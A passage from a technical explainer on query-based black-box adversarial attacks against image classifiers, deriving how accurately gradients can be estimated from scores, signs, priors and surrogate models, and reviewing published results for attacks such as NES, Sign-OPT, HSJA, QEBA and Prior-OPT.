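With perpendicular directions, this is also the least-squares estimate, so the attacker cannot combine the same slopes in a better way. Choosing each direction based on earlier slopes doesn't help either, because whatever those slopes were, the rest of the gradient is equally likely to point anywhere in the remaining dimensions.

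Most attacks draw their directions independently, so the directions overlap slightly. A theorem that Cheng and colleagues proved for the RGF estimator implies that the squared similarity is then about q/(d + q − 1). With 200 directions in 150,528 dimensions, the overlap makes almost no difference. With q = d, perpendicular directions recover the gradient exactly, while independent ones reach a similarity of only about 0.71. The 2018 NES attack tested 25 pairs of opposite points per estimate on Inception v3, for which the formula gives a similarity of about 0.01.

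### One bit per direction

Now suppose the attacker learns only whether each slope is positive or negative, as in Sign-OPT. The estimate becomes

ĝ = Σ sign(βᵢ)uᵢ

This vector has length √q, and its inner product with g is Σ|βᵢ|, so its cosine similarity is Σ|βᵢ|/√q. In high dimensions, each slope behaves like a Gaussian number with standard deviation 1/√d, whose average absolute value is √(2/(πd)). Adding q of these and dividing by √q gives

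cos(ĝ, g) ≈ √(2q/(πd))

Ma and colleagues proved the exact version for Sign-OPT with perpendicular directions:

E[cos(ĝ, g)] = √q · Γ(d/2) / (√π · Γ((d+1)/2))

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The approximation is already accurate to about one part in 10,000 for a CIFAR10 image, which has 3,072 coordinates. The proof assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same input, and that the test steps are short enough for each answer to match the sign of the slope.

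Discarding the magnitudes multiplies the similarity by √(2/π), or about 0.80. This is also the similarity between a Gaussian gradient and its own sign vector. The two match because, with q = d, the one-bit estimate is the gradient's sign vector in a randomly rotated set of axes, where the entries are nearly Gaussian. A one-bit estimate from perpendicular directions therefore cannot exceed a similarity of 0.80. Below that limit, the attacker can make up for the lost magnitudes by testing π/2, or about 1.57, times as many directions.

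| Directions | ImageNet, slopes | ImageNet, signs | CIFAR10, slopes | CIFAR10, signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.009 | 0.081 | 0.064 |
| 200 | 0.036 | 0.029 | 0.255 | 0.204 |
| 1,000 | 0.082 | 0.065 | 0.571 | 0.455 |
| 3,000 | 0.141 | 0.113 | 0.988 | 0.788 |

The table compares equal numbers of directions, but a hard-label attacker needs a comparison at equal numbers of queries. A sign takes one query, while a slope takes a binary search. If each search takes ten queries, 200 queries give either 200 signs, for a similarity of 0.029 on ImageNet, or 20 slopes, for 0.012. Signs give the higher similarity for the same number of queries whenever a slope takes more than 1.57 queries. At ten queries per slope, an attacker who uses signs reaches the same similarity with about 6.4 times fewer queries, which fits experiments in which Sign-OPT used five to ten times fewer queries than OPT.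 A score-based attacker gets the slope from the same query as the sign, so discarding the slope's size saves no queries.

By the one-bit law, HSJA's first gradient estimate on a 224-by-224 image, which uses 100 queries, has a similarity of about 0.021 to the true gradient. The similarity doesn't reach 0.041 until the sixteenth iteration, when the estimate uses 400 queries.

Individual estimates usually fall close to these averages. The formula Ma and colleagues give for the expected squared similarity implies a standard deviation of about 0.6/√d, whatever the value of q. For ImageNet that is 0.0016, so 200 signs nearly always give a similarity between 0.026 and 0.032. The similarity can never be negative, because every term |βᵢ| adds to it. In two or three dimensions, the similarity varies much more by chance, and a couple of directions may cover most of the space, which is why the small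 worked examples in earlier sections reached similarities above 0.9.

An attacker who knows nothing about the gradient beforehand can do only slightly better than asking random yes-or-no questions. With q one-bit answers, there are at most 2^q different estimates. For a random gradient, the closest of 2^q vectors has an expected similarity of at most √(2 ln 2 · q/d), or about 1.18√(q/d). This limit also applies if the attacker chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. For 200 answers on ImageNet, the limit is 0.043, about 1.5 times what random directions achieve.

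### Bias and variance at the decision boundary

Chen and colleagues proved for HSJA that the similarity of the expected estimate to the true gradient approaches 1 as the test step δ shrinks. This is consistent with the one-bit law, which gives a similarity of only 0.029 for 200 queries, because the theorem is about the average of infinitely many estimates and the law is about a single one.

An estimate from 200 signs has a small part along the gradient and a perpendicular part about 34 times as long. The perpendicular part is due to variance. It points in a different direction each time, so it cancels out when the attacker averages many estimates. Averaging 100 such estimates, which takes 20,000 queries, would raise the cosine similarity with the gradient to about 0.28. Bias is the error that would remain after averaging infinitely many estimates, so more queries at the same settings cannot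 remove it.

Curvature causes bias because it can reverse some of the answers. A test step of length δ in direction u changes the margin S by δ⟨∇S, u⟩, give or take at most Lδ²/2, where L again limits how fast the gradient of S changes. Let a be the component of u along the boundary's normal. The answer is certain to match the sign of a if |a| is greater than

w = Lδ / (2‖∇S‖)

For directions closer to parallel with the boundary, the boundary's curvature may determine the answer instead. A longer test step or a more sharply curved boundary widens the range of directions for which this can happen.

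Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *QEBA*, a hard-label attack that extends HSJA, used the same band to bound the similarity of a single estimate. For q perpendicular directions drawn from the whole input space, they proved

(2(1 − w²)^((d−1)/2) − 1) · c√(q/d) ≤ E[cos(ĝ, ∇S)] ≤ c√(q/d)

The lower limit assumes the worst case, in which curvature reverses every doubtful answer. As δ goes to zero, the two limits meet. The coefficient c depends on the dimension and lies between 2/π and 1. In high dimensions it is √(2/π), so the upper limit is the one-bit law that Ma and colleagues derived for Sign-OPT five years later. For 100 queries on a 224-by-224 image, Li and colleagues calculated a similarity of about 0.02.

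The band's effect depends on the size of w relative to 1/√d, the typical size of a. The lower limit is still 77% of the upper one when w is half that size, but it falls to zero when w reaches 1.18 times that size.

HSJA's theorem gives a much weaker guarantee than QEBA's when the boundary is curved. Its lower bound on the similarity of the expected estimate is 1 − 4.5w²d², which is useful only if w is well below 1/d. Suppose the attack begins its binary search at a distance of 30 from the original picture, so HSJA sets δ to 30/150,528, or about 0.0002. Suppose also that L/‖∇S‖ is 0.1, which allows the boundary to bend with a radius as small as 10. Then w is about 0.00001, and HSJA's bound is about −9, which is uninformative because a cosine is never below −1. QEBA's two limits differ by less than 0.002%, so nearly all the error in this example is variance. HSJA's bound is looser because its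 proof allows every doubtful direction to pull the average sideways by its full length, although directions spread over a high-dimensional sphere largely cancel whatever the answers are. Even if the boundary were 100 times more sharply curved, QEBA's lower limit would be only 14% below its upper one.

Shrinking δ alone can't remove the bias, because the binary search leaves a small distance to the boundary, which Chen and colleagues list as a separate source of bias. To find out how the errors balance, they attacked a ResNet trained on CIFAR10 and compared HSJA's estimates with the true gradient at six stages between iterations 10 and 60. They tried test steps from 0.01 to 100 times their recommended length, and the recommended length gave the highest average similarity. Subtracting the mean answer improved the estimates further, most of all when the length was badly chosen and the answers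 were unevenly split.

### Would a sparse gradient be easier to find?

The square-root law assumes that the gradient may point in any direction. If only s of its d entries were large, methods from compressed sensing could estimate it more accurately than the law predicts for the same number of queries.

*A One-bit, Comparison-Based Gradient Estimator* (Cai, McKenzie and colleagues, 2022) applies compressed sensing to optimisation in which each query compares two points and returns only one bit, indicating which has the higher loss. The main motivation is human feedback. For example, someone wearing a robotic exoskeleton can say which of two settings is more comfortable but may be unable to score either reliably. Sign-OPT's queries are comparisons of the same kind, since each shows whether the boundary is nearer or farther in a new direction.

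Given directions zᵢ and answers yᵢ of +1 or −1, their estimator picks the vector v that maximises

Σ yᵢ⟨zᵢ, v⟩, subject to ‖v‖₂ ≤ 1 and ‖v‖₁ ≤ √s

Without the second condition, the solution would be the usual signed sum, scaled to length 1. A vector of length 1 that meets the second condition cannot spread evenly over more than s coordinates, so the estimator has to drop many small entries, most of which are noise. If the true gradient, scaled to length 1, meets both conditions, then the squared error is at most τ with high probability after

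C · s · log(2d/s) / (τ²(p − ½)²)

answers, where p is the probability that each answer is right and C is a constant. The dimension d now appears only inside a logarithm.

Whether this helps depends on s. The smallest s that satisfies the condition is ‖g‖₁²/‖g‖₂², which is d times the squared cosine similarity between the gradient and its sign vector. In the earlier example of a gradient with 100 entries of magnitude 10 and 9,900 of magnitude 0.1, s is about 392, and s · log(2d/s) is about 1,540. That is well below d = 10,000, although the constant and the accuracy terms could cancel the saving. For a gradient with Gaussian entries, s is 0.64d and the same expression comes to 0.73d, which is again proportional to the dimension. Cai and colleagues also cite a proof that, without some structure of this kind, any comparison-based optimiser needs a number of queries at least proportional to d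 in the worst case.

A score-based attacker could in theory do even better. Qiu and Tong (2024), in *Gradient Compressed Sensing*, estimate a gradient with s dominant entries using a number of queries proportional to s · log log(d/s). Their method, GraCe, randomly divides the coordinates into groups small enough that most contain no more than one large entry, then finds the large entry in a group by comparing two changes in the loss.

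Suppose that in a group of eight coordinates, the sixth has a slope of 5 and the others have slopes of 0.1. Raising every coordinate by a small amount ε raises the loss by 5.7ε. Raising the first coordinate by ε, the second by 2ε and so on up to 8ε raises the loss by 33ε. The ratio is 5.8, which rounds to 6, the number of the large coordinate. This takes two queries besides the one at the starting point, however many coordinates the group has. But if the other slopes were 0.5, the ratio would be 45/8.5, or 5.3, and the attacker would pick the fifth coordinate by mistake. GraCe guards against this by giving coordinates random signs and numbering blocks of them instead of single coordinates. It keeps the block that the ratio identifies, divides it again and repeats, with more blocks in each round. It then measures the slopes of the remaining candidates one at a time.

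Qiu and Tong tested GraCe against 12 other methods on functions with 10,000 coordinates, and it clearly beat them. However, its guarantee requires the large entry in a group to be about 135 times as large in magnitude as the l2 norm of the group's other entries. GraCe also needs the ratio of two loss changes, which cannot be computed from labels alone.

Image classifiers don't appear to have sparse gradients. Ilyas and colleagues found no significant sparsity in those of Inception v3, whether they represented the gradients using pixels, wavelets (patterns at different scales and positions), or axes fitted to the data by principal component analysis. They acknowledge that the gradients might still be sparse in some other basis.

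Even gradients without a sparse structure have some entries larger than others. If the entries were Gaussian, the largest 1% would hold about 8% of the squared length, and an attacker who knew exactly those entries would have a similarity of 0.29. On ImageNet that is 1,505 entries, whereas measuring slopes along 1,505 random directions gives a similarity of only 0.10. But most of the largest entries would be only about three times the typical size, much too small for GraCe's guarantee to apply. Ilyas and colleagues found a different regularity, that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradient entries, which lets an attacker reduce d by searching a smaller space.

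## What can an attacker know about the gradient before asking?

The square-root law applies to an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient's direction, but most attackers know something. They know that the input is a picture, they can look back at earlier queries, and they may have a surrogate model. Such a prior can shrink the space the attacker has to search or supply a first guess that the attacker corrects with queries.

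### Nearby pixels and earlier steps

Ilyas and colleagues identified one prior of each kind. For the first, they divided image gradients into square tiles and averaged the entries in each tile, separately for each colour. Over 5,000 ImageNet images, the averaged gradients stayed fairly similar to the real ones, even with large tiles. An attacker can therefore estimate one number per tile and colour. With tiles of 6 by 6 pixels, an Inception v3 input has about 7,500 unknowns instead of 268,203.

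The second prior comes from earlier steps of the same attack. In NES attacks on 1,000 images, the true gradients at successive steps had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. They were still correlated when a single step had an l2 norm of 4, which is about the typical limit for the whole perturbation.

But the attacker has only an estimate of the last gradient. If that estimate has similarity c to the old gradient, and its errors are unrelated to how the gradient changes, its similarity to the new gradient is about 0.9c. The best combination of this estimate with q new slopes has a squared similarity of about 0.81c² + q/d. After many steps, c settles at √(q/(0.19d)), which is 2.3 times the similarity from the new slopes alone. Reusing old estimates therefore improves accuracy as much as making 5.3 times as many queries at every step.

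### The bandit attack

Ilyas and colleagues combined both priors using bandit optimisation, in which a player repeatedly chooses an action and learns only how well that action did. In their attack, the action is a guess v at the gradient, and its payoff is the slope of the loss along v. The attacker keeps a running guess and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a random direction u and form two variants of the guess, v + δu and v − δu.
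2. Query the model a short distance ε along each variant.
3. Move v towards u if the first loss is higher, or away from u if it is lower.
4. Move the picture one step along v.

Under an l2 limit, the third step is

v ← v + η · u · (L(x + ε(v + δu)) − L(x + ε(v − δu))) / (δε)

where η sets how fast the guess changes. If the loss is linear over such a short distance, v cancels out of the difference, and the update is 2η⟨∇L, u⟩u. This is a single-direction gradient estimate like those that NES averages, so the running guess is a sum of estimates from all the steps so far.

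On the three-coordinate classifier, the bandit attacker can use the two directions that illustrated SPSA, (1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, 1). With η = 0.5 and a starting guess of zero, its guess v is (−1.5, −1.5, 1.5) after the first round and (−6, 3, −3) after the second. The second guess points the same way as SPSA's average from the same four queries, but the bandit attacker has moved the picture once by then.

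Under an l-infinity limit, the attacker keeps every entry of v between −1 and 1, so that (1 + v)/2 acts as a probability that the coordinate's sign is positive. Each round raises or lowers this probability, and entries of v approach 1 or −1 when the evidence about their sign is consistent. To add the tile prior, the attacker stores one entry of v per tile and colour and enlarges v to full size before each query.

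In 2018 tests on Inception v3 with 10,000 queries allowed per image, NES failed on 22.2% of images under an l-infinity limit. The time prior alone cut the failure rate to 11.6%. With both priors, the attack failed on 4.6% of images and averaged 1,117 queries per success. On the images that NES had also fooled, it averaged 703 queries, compared with 1,735 for NES. Under an l2 limit, the time prior made little difference, with 30.4% failures against 34.4% for NES, but adding tiles cut failures to 15.5%. On VGG16 under an l2 limit, the bandit attack failed more often than NES, on 17.2% of images against 11.6%, though the team had tuned both attacks on Inception v3. In 2026, Chen and colleagues adapted the bandit attack and five other score-based methods to steer an image generator.

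### What a smaller space leaves out

Tiles restrict the search to a subspace, and an attacker can choose others. Suppose the subspace has n dimensions, and let ρ be the length of the part of the gradient that lies in it, divided by the gradient's full length. Li and colleagues proved for QEBA that the one-bit law then becomes

cos(ĝ, g) ≈ ρ · √(2q/(πn))

Searching only the subspace multiplies the similarity by ρ√(d/n) compared with searching the whole space. For a random subspace, ρ ≈ √(n/d), so this factor is about 1. The subspace helps only if it contains more of the gradient than a random one would.

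In Li and colleagues' experiments, a subspace with a sixteenth of the dimensions could keep half of the gradient's length. The gain is then 0.5 × 4 = 2, so with 100 queries on a 224-by-224 image, the similarity rises from about 0.02 to 0.04. (They give 0.06, which doesn't match their formula.) Without the subspace, the attacker would need four times as many queries for the same improvement.

But the similarity can never exceed ρ, no matter how many queries the attacker makes. In the three-coordinate classifier, an attacker who always changes x₁ and x₃ by the same amount can find (−1.75, 1, −1.75), which has a similarity of 0.83 to the gradient. Tying x₁ to x₂ instead replaces their slopes of −3 and 1 with their average, −1. The best estimate is then (−1, −1, −0.5), with a similarity of 0.47. If the two slopes had been 3 and −3, they would have averaged to zero.

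QEBA offers three subspaces, each with 9,408 dimensions instead of the full 150,528. The spatial version draws a random picture of 56 by 56 pixels and enlarges it smoothly. The low-frequency version uses only the slowest-varying wave patterns. The learned version applies principal component analysis (PCA) to gradients from five surrogate models and keeps the directions in which those gradients vary most. Li and colleagues ran targeted attacks on a ResNet-18 with 50 pairs of ImageNet pictures. The table shows how often the perturbation's l2 norm fell below about 12.3.

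| Queries | HSJA, whole space | Spatial | Low-frequency | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 16% | 40% | 42% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 74% | 76% | 74% |
| 20,000 | 84% | 98% | 96% | 98% |

With 50 pairs, the differences between the three subspaces are too small to matter, but all three clearly beat the whole space. They also did better at a stricter limit of about 3.9, succeeding on 66% to 70% of pairs after 20,000 queries, compared with 28% for HSJA. Discarding part of the gradient was therefore not yet limiting their success.

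### Low-rank perturbations

A perturbation of one colour channel is a matrix with one entry per pixel. Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into a sum of patterns, each the product of one column and one row, and gives each pattern a strength called its singular value. A matrix is nearly low-rank if a few of these patterns account for most of it.

In *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how white-box attacks change the singular values of images. About 70% of the relative changes were close to zero on ImageNet, and about 80% on CUB-200, a set of bird photographs. They then rebuilt the perturbations for 1,000 images from only the strongest 20% of their patterns, and the median l2 norm rose from 2.27 to 2.44. Dropping patterns can only shorten a perturbation, so 2.44 is presumably the length the rebuilt version needs to fool the model.

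Some of this concentration occurs in any matrix. In a large square matrix of random noise, the strongest 20% of patterns hold about 54% of the squared length. If the original perturbation were such noise and took the shortest path to a flat boundary, the rebuilt version would have to be about 37% longer. The measured increase was 7%, so real perturbations are more structured than noise.

Liu and colleagues also give a proof that perturbations are low-rank. A classifier with C classes has C outputs, and the gradient of any loss is a weighted sum of the gradients of those outputs. At a given input, it therefore lies in a subspace of at most C dimensions, or 1,000 for ImageNet. An attacker who knew this subspace could reach a similarity of 0.36 with 200 one-bit answers. But finding the subspace requires the target's gradients, and it changes with the picture. The proof limits the directions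 a gradient can take, but the team measured a different property, the rank of a perturbation as a matrix.

The attack has to learn its search space from other data. Liu and colleagues compute gradients of a reference model on about 9,000 other pictures and use methods for explaining predictions to mark the parts that matter most. They then train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it. The second half of the autoencoder turns short random vectors into search directions for existing attacks. The table gives median l2 norms on 100 images per row, after enough queries that each attack had nearly stopped improving.

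| Attack and target | Ordinary directions | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| HSJA, vision transformer (ImageNet) | 1.63 | 1.07 |
| HSJA, ResNet-50 (birds) | 2.64 | 0.82 |
| HSJA, ResNet-34 (cars) | 2.94 | 2.51 |
| Sign-OPT, vision transformer (ImageNet) | 5.57 | 1.71 |
| Sign-OPT, ResNet-50 (birds) | 3.05 | 0.55 |
| Bandit attack, bird classifier | 11.18 | 2.73 |

The auxiliary pictures need not resemble the target's training data. Against a bird classifier trained from scratch, HSJA's median was 1.81 with ordinary directions, about 0.6 with directions learned from ImageNet, and about 0.76 with those learned from photographs of faces.

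PCA on the same 9,000 pictures did no better than ordinary directions, although it had helped in QEBA, which used 280,000 examples. The smaller amount of data may explain the difference. With one gradient per picture, the gradients span at most 9,000 dimensions, so keeping 9,024 components discarded nothing.

### Starting from a surrogate's gradient

An attacker with a surrogate model can compute the surrogate's gradient at the current input without querying the target. How much this helps depends on α, the cosine similarity between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) reports that, in tests on handwritten 8s and 9s, the perturbations optimised against the two models were more alike when this similarity was higher.

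The gradient similarity between two models may be close to zero. *FlyHack* (2026) compares 50 models of a fly's visual system with six small convolutional networks. The average similarity was 0.14 among the fly models and −0.005 between the two families. Even convolutional networks of the same size that differed only in their random starting points averaged −0.08, though over only six ordered pairs. These models are unusual, so the results are weak evidence about ImageNet classifiers, but they show that an attacker should measure α rather than assume it.

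P-RGF, the prior-guided version of the random gradient-free estimator, does this in the score-based setting. Cheng and colleagues tilt every random direction towards the surrogate's gradient:

u = √λ · v + √(1 − λ) · w

Here v is the surrogate's gradient scaled to length 1, w is a random direction perpendicular to v, and λ sets the strength of the tilt. To estimate the length of the target's gradient, the attacker measures slopes along ten random directions, multiplies their mean square by d and takes the square root. The attacker then measures the slope along v and divides it by this length to get α. If α is negative, the attacker reverses v, so a surrogate whose gradient reliably points the wrong way is as useful as one whose gradient points the right way.

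Cheng and colleagues derived the best λ for a given α, q and d. With 50 directions on Inception v3, the best λ is 0 when α is below about 0.002, so the attacker ignores the surrogate. When α exceeds about 0.019, the best λ is 1, so the attacker uses the surrogate's gradient alone and saves the 50 queries. This upper threshold is low because an estimate from 50 random slopes has a similarity of only 0.014 to the true gradient.

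In tests on 1,000 ImageNet images under an l2 limit, with a ResNet-152 as surrogate, P-RGF cut the mean number of queries per success on Inception v3 from 1,309 to 745, and adding a tile prior cut it to 649. On ResNet-50, which is more similar to the surrogate, the mean fell from 673 to 265. Success rates stayed above 98%. Fixed values of λ did worse, partly because the surrogate's gradient was most useful early in the attack and became less similar to the target's as the image changed.

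*On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms* (2021) proves convergence for this estimator and for a version that uses past estimates as the prior. The proofs assume exact slopes, and the paper leaves non-convex functions, such as the losses of neural networks, to future work.

### Surrogates when the model returns only labels

Ma and colleagues added surrogates to Sign-OPT, which estimates the gradient of the boundary distance r(θ). The attacker first finds the surrogate's boundary along the current direction θ. It then holds the distance fixed and uses the gradient of the surrogate's margin at that point as the prior.

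The best estimate that a set of directions allows is the projection of the true gradient onto their span, meaning all the vectors that the attacker can build by combining them. The attacker first removes any overlap, which leaves a prior p and random directions u₁, …, u_{q−1}, all of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. The projection is then

v* = ⟨∇r, p⟩ · p + Σ ⟨∇r, uᵢ⟩ · uᵢ

Each direction gets a weight equal to its slope, which a hard-label attacker can measure only by binary search.

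Like Sign-OPT, Prior-Sign-OPT replaces every slope with its sign, including the slope along the prior, p. A prior from a good surrogate therefore gets no more weight than a single random direction. Prior-OPT uses signs only for the random directions and adds the signed directions into one vector, v⊥. It then measures the slopes along p and v⊥ by binary search and weights the two vectors by their slopes, so a poor prior, whose slope is near zero, gets almost no weight.

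Suppose the surrogate's gradient has a similarity of 0.2 to the true gradient on an image with 150,528 coordinates, and the attacker uses 200 directions in total. Ma and colleagues' formulas give these similarities:

| Estimate | Similarity |
|---|---|
| 200 random directions, signs only | 0.029 |
| Prior-Sign-OPT | 0.042 |
| Surrogate alone | 0.200 |
| Prior-OPT | 0.202 |

The surrogate is as useful as about 9,500 one-bit answers, and the random directions add almost nothing to it. Prior-OPT gives the surrogate seven times the weight of v⊥. If the surrogate's similarity were only 0.01, v⊥ would get about three times the surrogate's weight, and the combined similarity would be 0.031, still slightly better than without a prior. Random directions matter much more on a CIFAR10 image, where a surrogate with a similarity of 0.2 and 199 random directions together reach about 0.28.

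### When the surrogate and the target differ

Ma and colleagues tested untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images. The table shows mean l2 norms after different numbers of queries. ResNet-50 is the only surrogate for both targets, and ConViT is a vision transformer.

| Target and method | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, Sign-OPT | 37.2 | 21.2 | 9.0 | 4.8 |
| ResNet-101, Prior-Sign-OPT, one surrogate | 34.2 | 18.7 | 6.1 | 3.0 |
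| ResNet-101, Prior-OPT, one surrogate | 18.4 | 7.1 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| ResNet-101, Prior-OPT, five surrogates | 15.6 | 5.4 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Vision transformer, Sign-OPT | 51.1 | 25.3 | 8.6 | 4.6 |
| Vision transformer, Prior-OPT, ResNet-50 | 42.8 | 22.7 | 8.8 | 5.2 |
| Vision transformer, Prior-OPT, ResNet-50 and ConViT | 26.5 | 11.3 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

Against ResNet-101, a similar surrogate reduced the perturbation by more than half at 10,000 queries. The same surrogate helped a little at first against the vision transformer, but by the end the attack did worse than Sign-OPT. The theory that a useless prior should do almost no harm assumes exact slopes and leaves out the queries spent on binary searches. Adding a transformer as a second surrogate restored the advantage.

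Prior-OPT was also not the best attack at every budget. After 1,000 queries on the vision transformer, an earlier surrogate-based attack called SQBA had reached 12.9 using ConViT, while Prior-OPT with two surrogates had reached 26.5.

In targeted attacks, Prior-OPT did better below 5,000 queries, but Prior-Sign-OPT did better later. After 20,000 queries on the vision transformer, Prior-OPT with both surrogates had a mean norm of 12.7, worse than Sign-OPT's 8.3, while Prior-Sign-OPT reached 7.5. One difficulty is that the direction leading to the chosen class in the target may not lead to it in the surrogate. The attacker must then choose a different class for the surrogate, which may make the surrogate's gradient less relevant.

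Targeted attacks are also much harder when the attacker relies almost entirely on surrogates. *Gradient Aligned Attacks via a Few Queries* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) allowed only five score-based queries per image. The attack used them to find the wrong classes to which the target model gave the highest probabilities, then weighted the surrogate's class gradients by those probabilities. Under an l2 limit, it made a VGG16 misclassify 80.7% of images with one surrogate and 93.5% with four. The success rates were only 2.3% and 13.5% when the attack had to produce a particular wrong label.

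## How accurate must an estimate be to fool the model?

Without a good surrogate, an attacker's estimate of an ImageNet gradient rarely has a cosine similarity above 0.2 with the true gradient, yet attacks that use such estimates fool most models within a few thousand queries. Ilyas and colleagues tested how many errors an attack can tolerate by corrupting exact gradients.

### Corrupting the signs on purpose

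They ran one FGSM step, with ε = 0.05, on each of 1,000 random ImageNet images. Before each step, they kept k percent of the gradient's signs and set each of the rest to +1 or −1 at random. They chose which signs to keep either at random or by taking the entries with the largest magnitudes. When they kept a random 20% of the signs, the model misclassified more than 60% of the images.

Keeping 20% of the signs makes the sign vector more accurate than it sounds. Half of the random replacements are right by chance, so about 60% of all signs agree with the gradient. If the loss is linear, the replacements that are right cancel those that are wrong, and the step gains on average

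(k/100) · ε · ‖∇L‖₁

which for k = 20 is a fifth of what an exact FGSM step gains. An exact step with ε = 0.01 would gain the same amount. Suppose ε* is the smallest limit at which an exact step reaches the decision boundary. The attacker then needs to keep a share of about ε*/ε of the signs. For an image with ε* = 0.01, that is 20% of the signs at a limit of 0.05, half of them at 0.02 and all of them at 0.01. The result therefore depends on how close the images are to the boundary compared with the limit.

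The limit of 0.05 was generous. It allows each colour value to change by about 13 levels out of 255, so a full step on Inception v3 has an l2 norm of 26. In the ZOO tests on Inception v3, Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack needed a mean l2 norm of only 0.37. If the gradient's entries are Gaussian, the step with 20% of the signs kept has a cosine similarity of 0.16 to the gradient. It therefore moves the picture about 4.1 along the gradient, eleven times the distance the white-box attack needed.

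The 60% also needs a correction, because Ilyas and colleagues describe it as a share of all 1,000 sampled images, which would include any the model already misclassified. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly found that their version of Inception v3 classified 792 of 1,000 sampled images correctly. If the same share holds here, the model misclassified about 208 images before the attack, and the damaged step fooled roughly half of the rest.

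Ilyas and colleagues plot the result for entirely random signs without giving a number. The lowest label on their vertical axis is 0.2, which suggests a rate of about a fifth or less. Images that the model misclassified before the attack could account for nearly all of it.

Other experiments confirm that random directions rarely change a classifier's label. In tests on pairs of CIFAR10 classes, *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) compares adversarial perturbations with random ones five times as long. Typically, fewer than 5% of images had their label changed by any of the random perturbations. For two images whose labels random perturbations could change, a cat and an aeroplane, the researchers drew 2,000 random perturbations ten times as long as the adversarial one. Only 4.15% of them changed the cat's label, and 0.2% changed the aeroplane's.

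### The replication on three datasets

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly repeated the experiment on MNIST, CIFAR10 and ImageNet, counting only images that the model classified correctly before the attack. They also ran it under l2 limits, which allow a sign step to change each coordinate by much less. The table gives both limits as changes per coordinate, where each coordinate ranges from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Images counted | Change under l-infinity limit | Change under l2 limit |
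|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 987 | 0.3 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR10 | 962 | 0.047 | 0.009 |
| ImageNet | 792 | 0.05 | 0.010 |

Under the l-infinity limits, keeping the signs of the largest 30% of gradient entries was enough to fool each of the three models on about 70% of images. This figure is not directly comparable with the first figure, because large entries contribute more to the loss. If the gradient's entries are Gaussian, the largest 30% hold about 58% of the total magnitude, so keeping their signs raises the loss about 58% as much as an exact step would. Keeping the signs of a random 30% would raise it only 30% as much.

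The axis labels start at 0 for MNIST, 0.1 for ImageNet and 0.3 for CIFAR10, so entirely random signs probably fooled the models on about those shares of images. On ImageNet, the labels end at 0.7, so getting the other 70% of the signs right can't have added much. Wrong signs did not cause most of the remaining failures at that limit. A single step of that length goes so far that the gradient at the original picture is no longer accurate. SignHunter, which measures the loss at the full perturbation, failed on only 2% of ImageNet images under the same limit.

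Success rates under the l2 limits were much lower on MNIST and CIFAR10, as the ε*/ε rule predicts. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly mention no such drop on ImageNet, although the l2 limit there also cut the change per coordinate to a fifth. An ImageNet picture has 87 times as many coordinates as a CIFAR10 picture, so equally small changes to each coordinate can have a larger total effect.

### Why a slight majority is enough

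Suppose a linear model has 10,000 coordinates, all with weights of size 1, and the attacker can change each coordinate by 0.01. The output has to change by 10 to reach the boundary. If the attacker gets every gradient sign right, the output changes by 100. If 60% are right, the 4,000 wrong signs cancel 4,000 of the right ones, and the remaining 2,000 change the output by 20. Getting 55% right would be just enough. Random signs change the output by 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, so they have essentially no chance of reaching 10.

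With only 100 coordinates, each with a weight of 100, a perfect step would still change the output by 100, and a step with 60% of its signs correct would change it by 20 on average. But the change from random signs would have a standard deviation of 10, so random signs would reach the boundary about one time in six. In high dimensions, random variation is much smaller relative to the average change, so a slight majority of correct signs works reliably. For a Gaussian gradient on Inception v3, keeping a random 20% of the signs and randomizing the rest gives an average gain of about 90 times the standard deviation of the random part.

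This argument holds only if the loss is nearly linear over the length of the step. Goodfellow and colleagues, who first explained adversarial examples this way, also tried a single gradient step on Gaussian noise. On CIFAR10, this made the network assign the noise to a chosen class 75.3% of the time, averaged over the ten classes. The rate was 100% for frogs and trucks but 24.7% for aeroplanes.

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved that one kind of network really is nearly linear at this scale. Their network has random weights and N neurons in its one hidden layer:

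f(x) = (1/√N) Σ aₗ ψ(wₗ · x)

Each aₗ is +1 or −1, each weight vector wₗ has a length of about 1, and ψ is the activation function. The sign of f gives the class, and the input has length √d. With high probability, three things hold as d grows:

- The output f(x) stays around 1 in size.
- The length of the gradient also stays roughly constant.
- The curvature in any direction is at most about 1/√d, ignoring logarithms.

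The gradient therefore hardly changes until the input has moved a distance comparable to its own length, √d. But the attacker only has to change the output by about 1, and a gradient step of constant length does that. The perturbation is then about 1/√d of the input's length, or 1/388 for a 224-by-224 colour image. The theorem covers smooth activation functions if N does not grow exponentially with d, and it covers ReLU if N is also somewhat larger than d.

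The theorem is about exact gradients, but its quantities also suggest what a coarse estimate can do. An estimate with similarity c has to go about 1/c times as far. With q exact slopes, c is √(q/d), so the perturbation's length is about √(d/q). Divided by the input's length √d, that is

1/√q

and the dimension has dropped out. Curvature shouldn't spoil this, because along a direction chosen without knowledge of the network it is typically only about 1/d. With 100 slopes, an attacker would need a perturbation about a tenth as long as the input, whether the input has a thousand coordinates or a million. An l-infinity limit of 0.05 allows about that much for a picture whose colour values are around 0.5. The calculation leaves out constants, and trained networks are not random, so it explains the scaling better than it predicts any particular attack.

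### How tiny similarities add up

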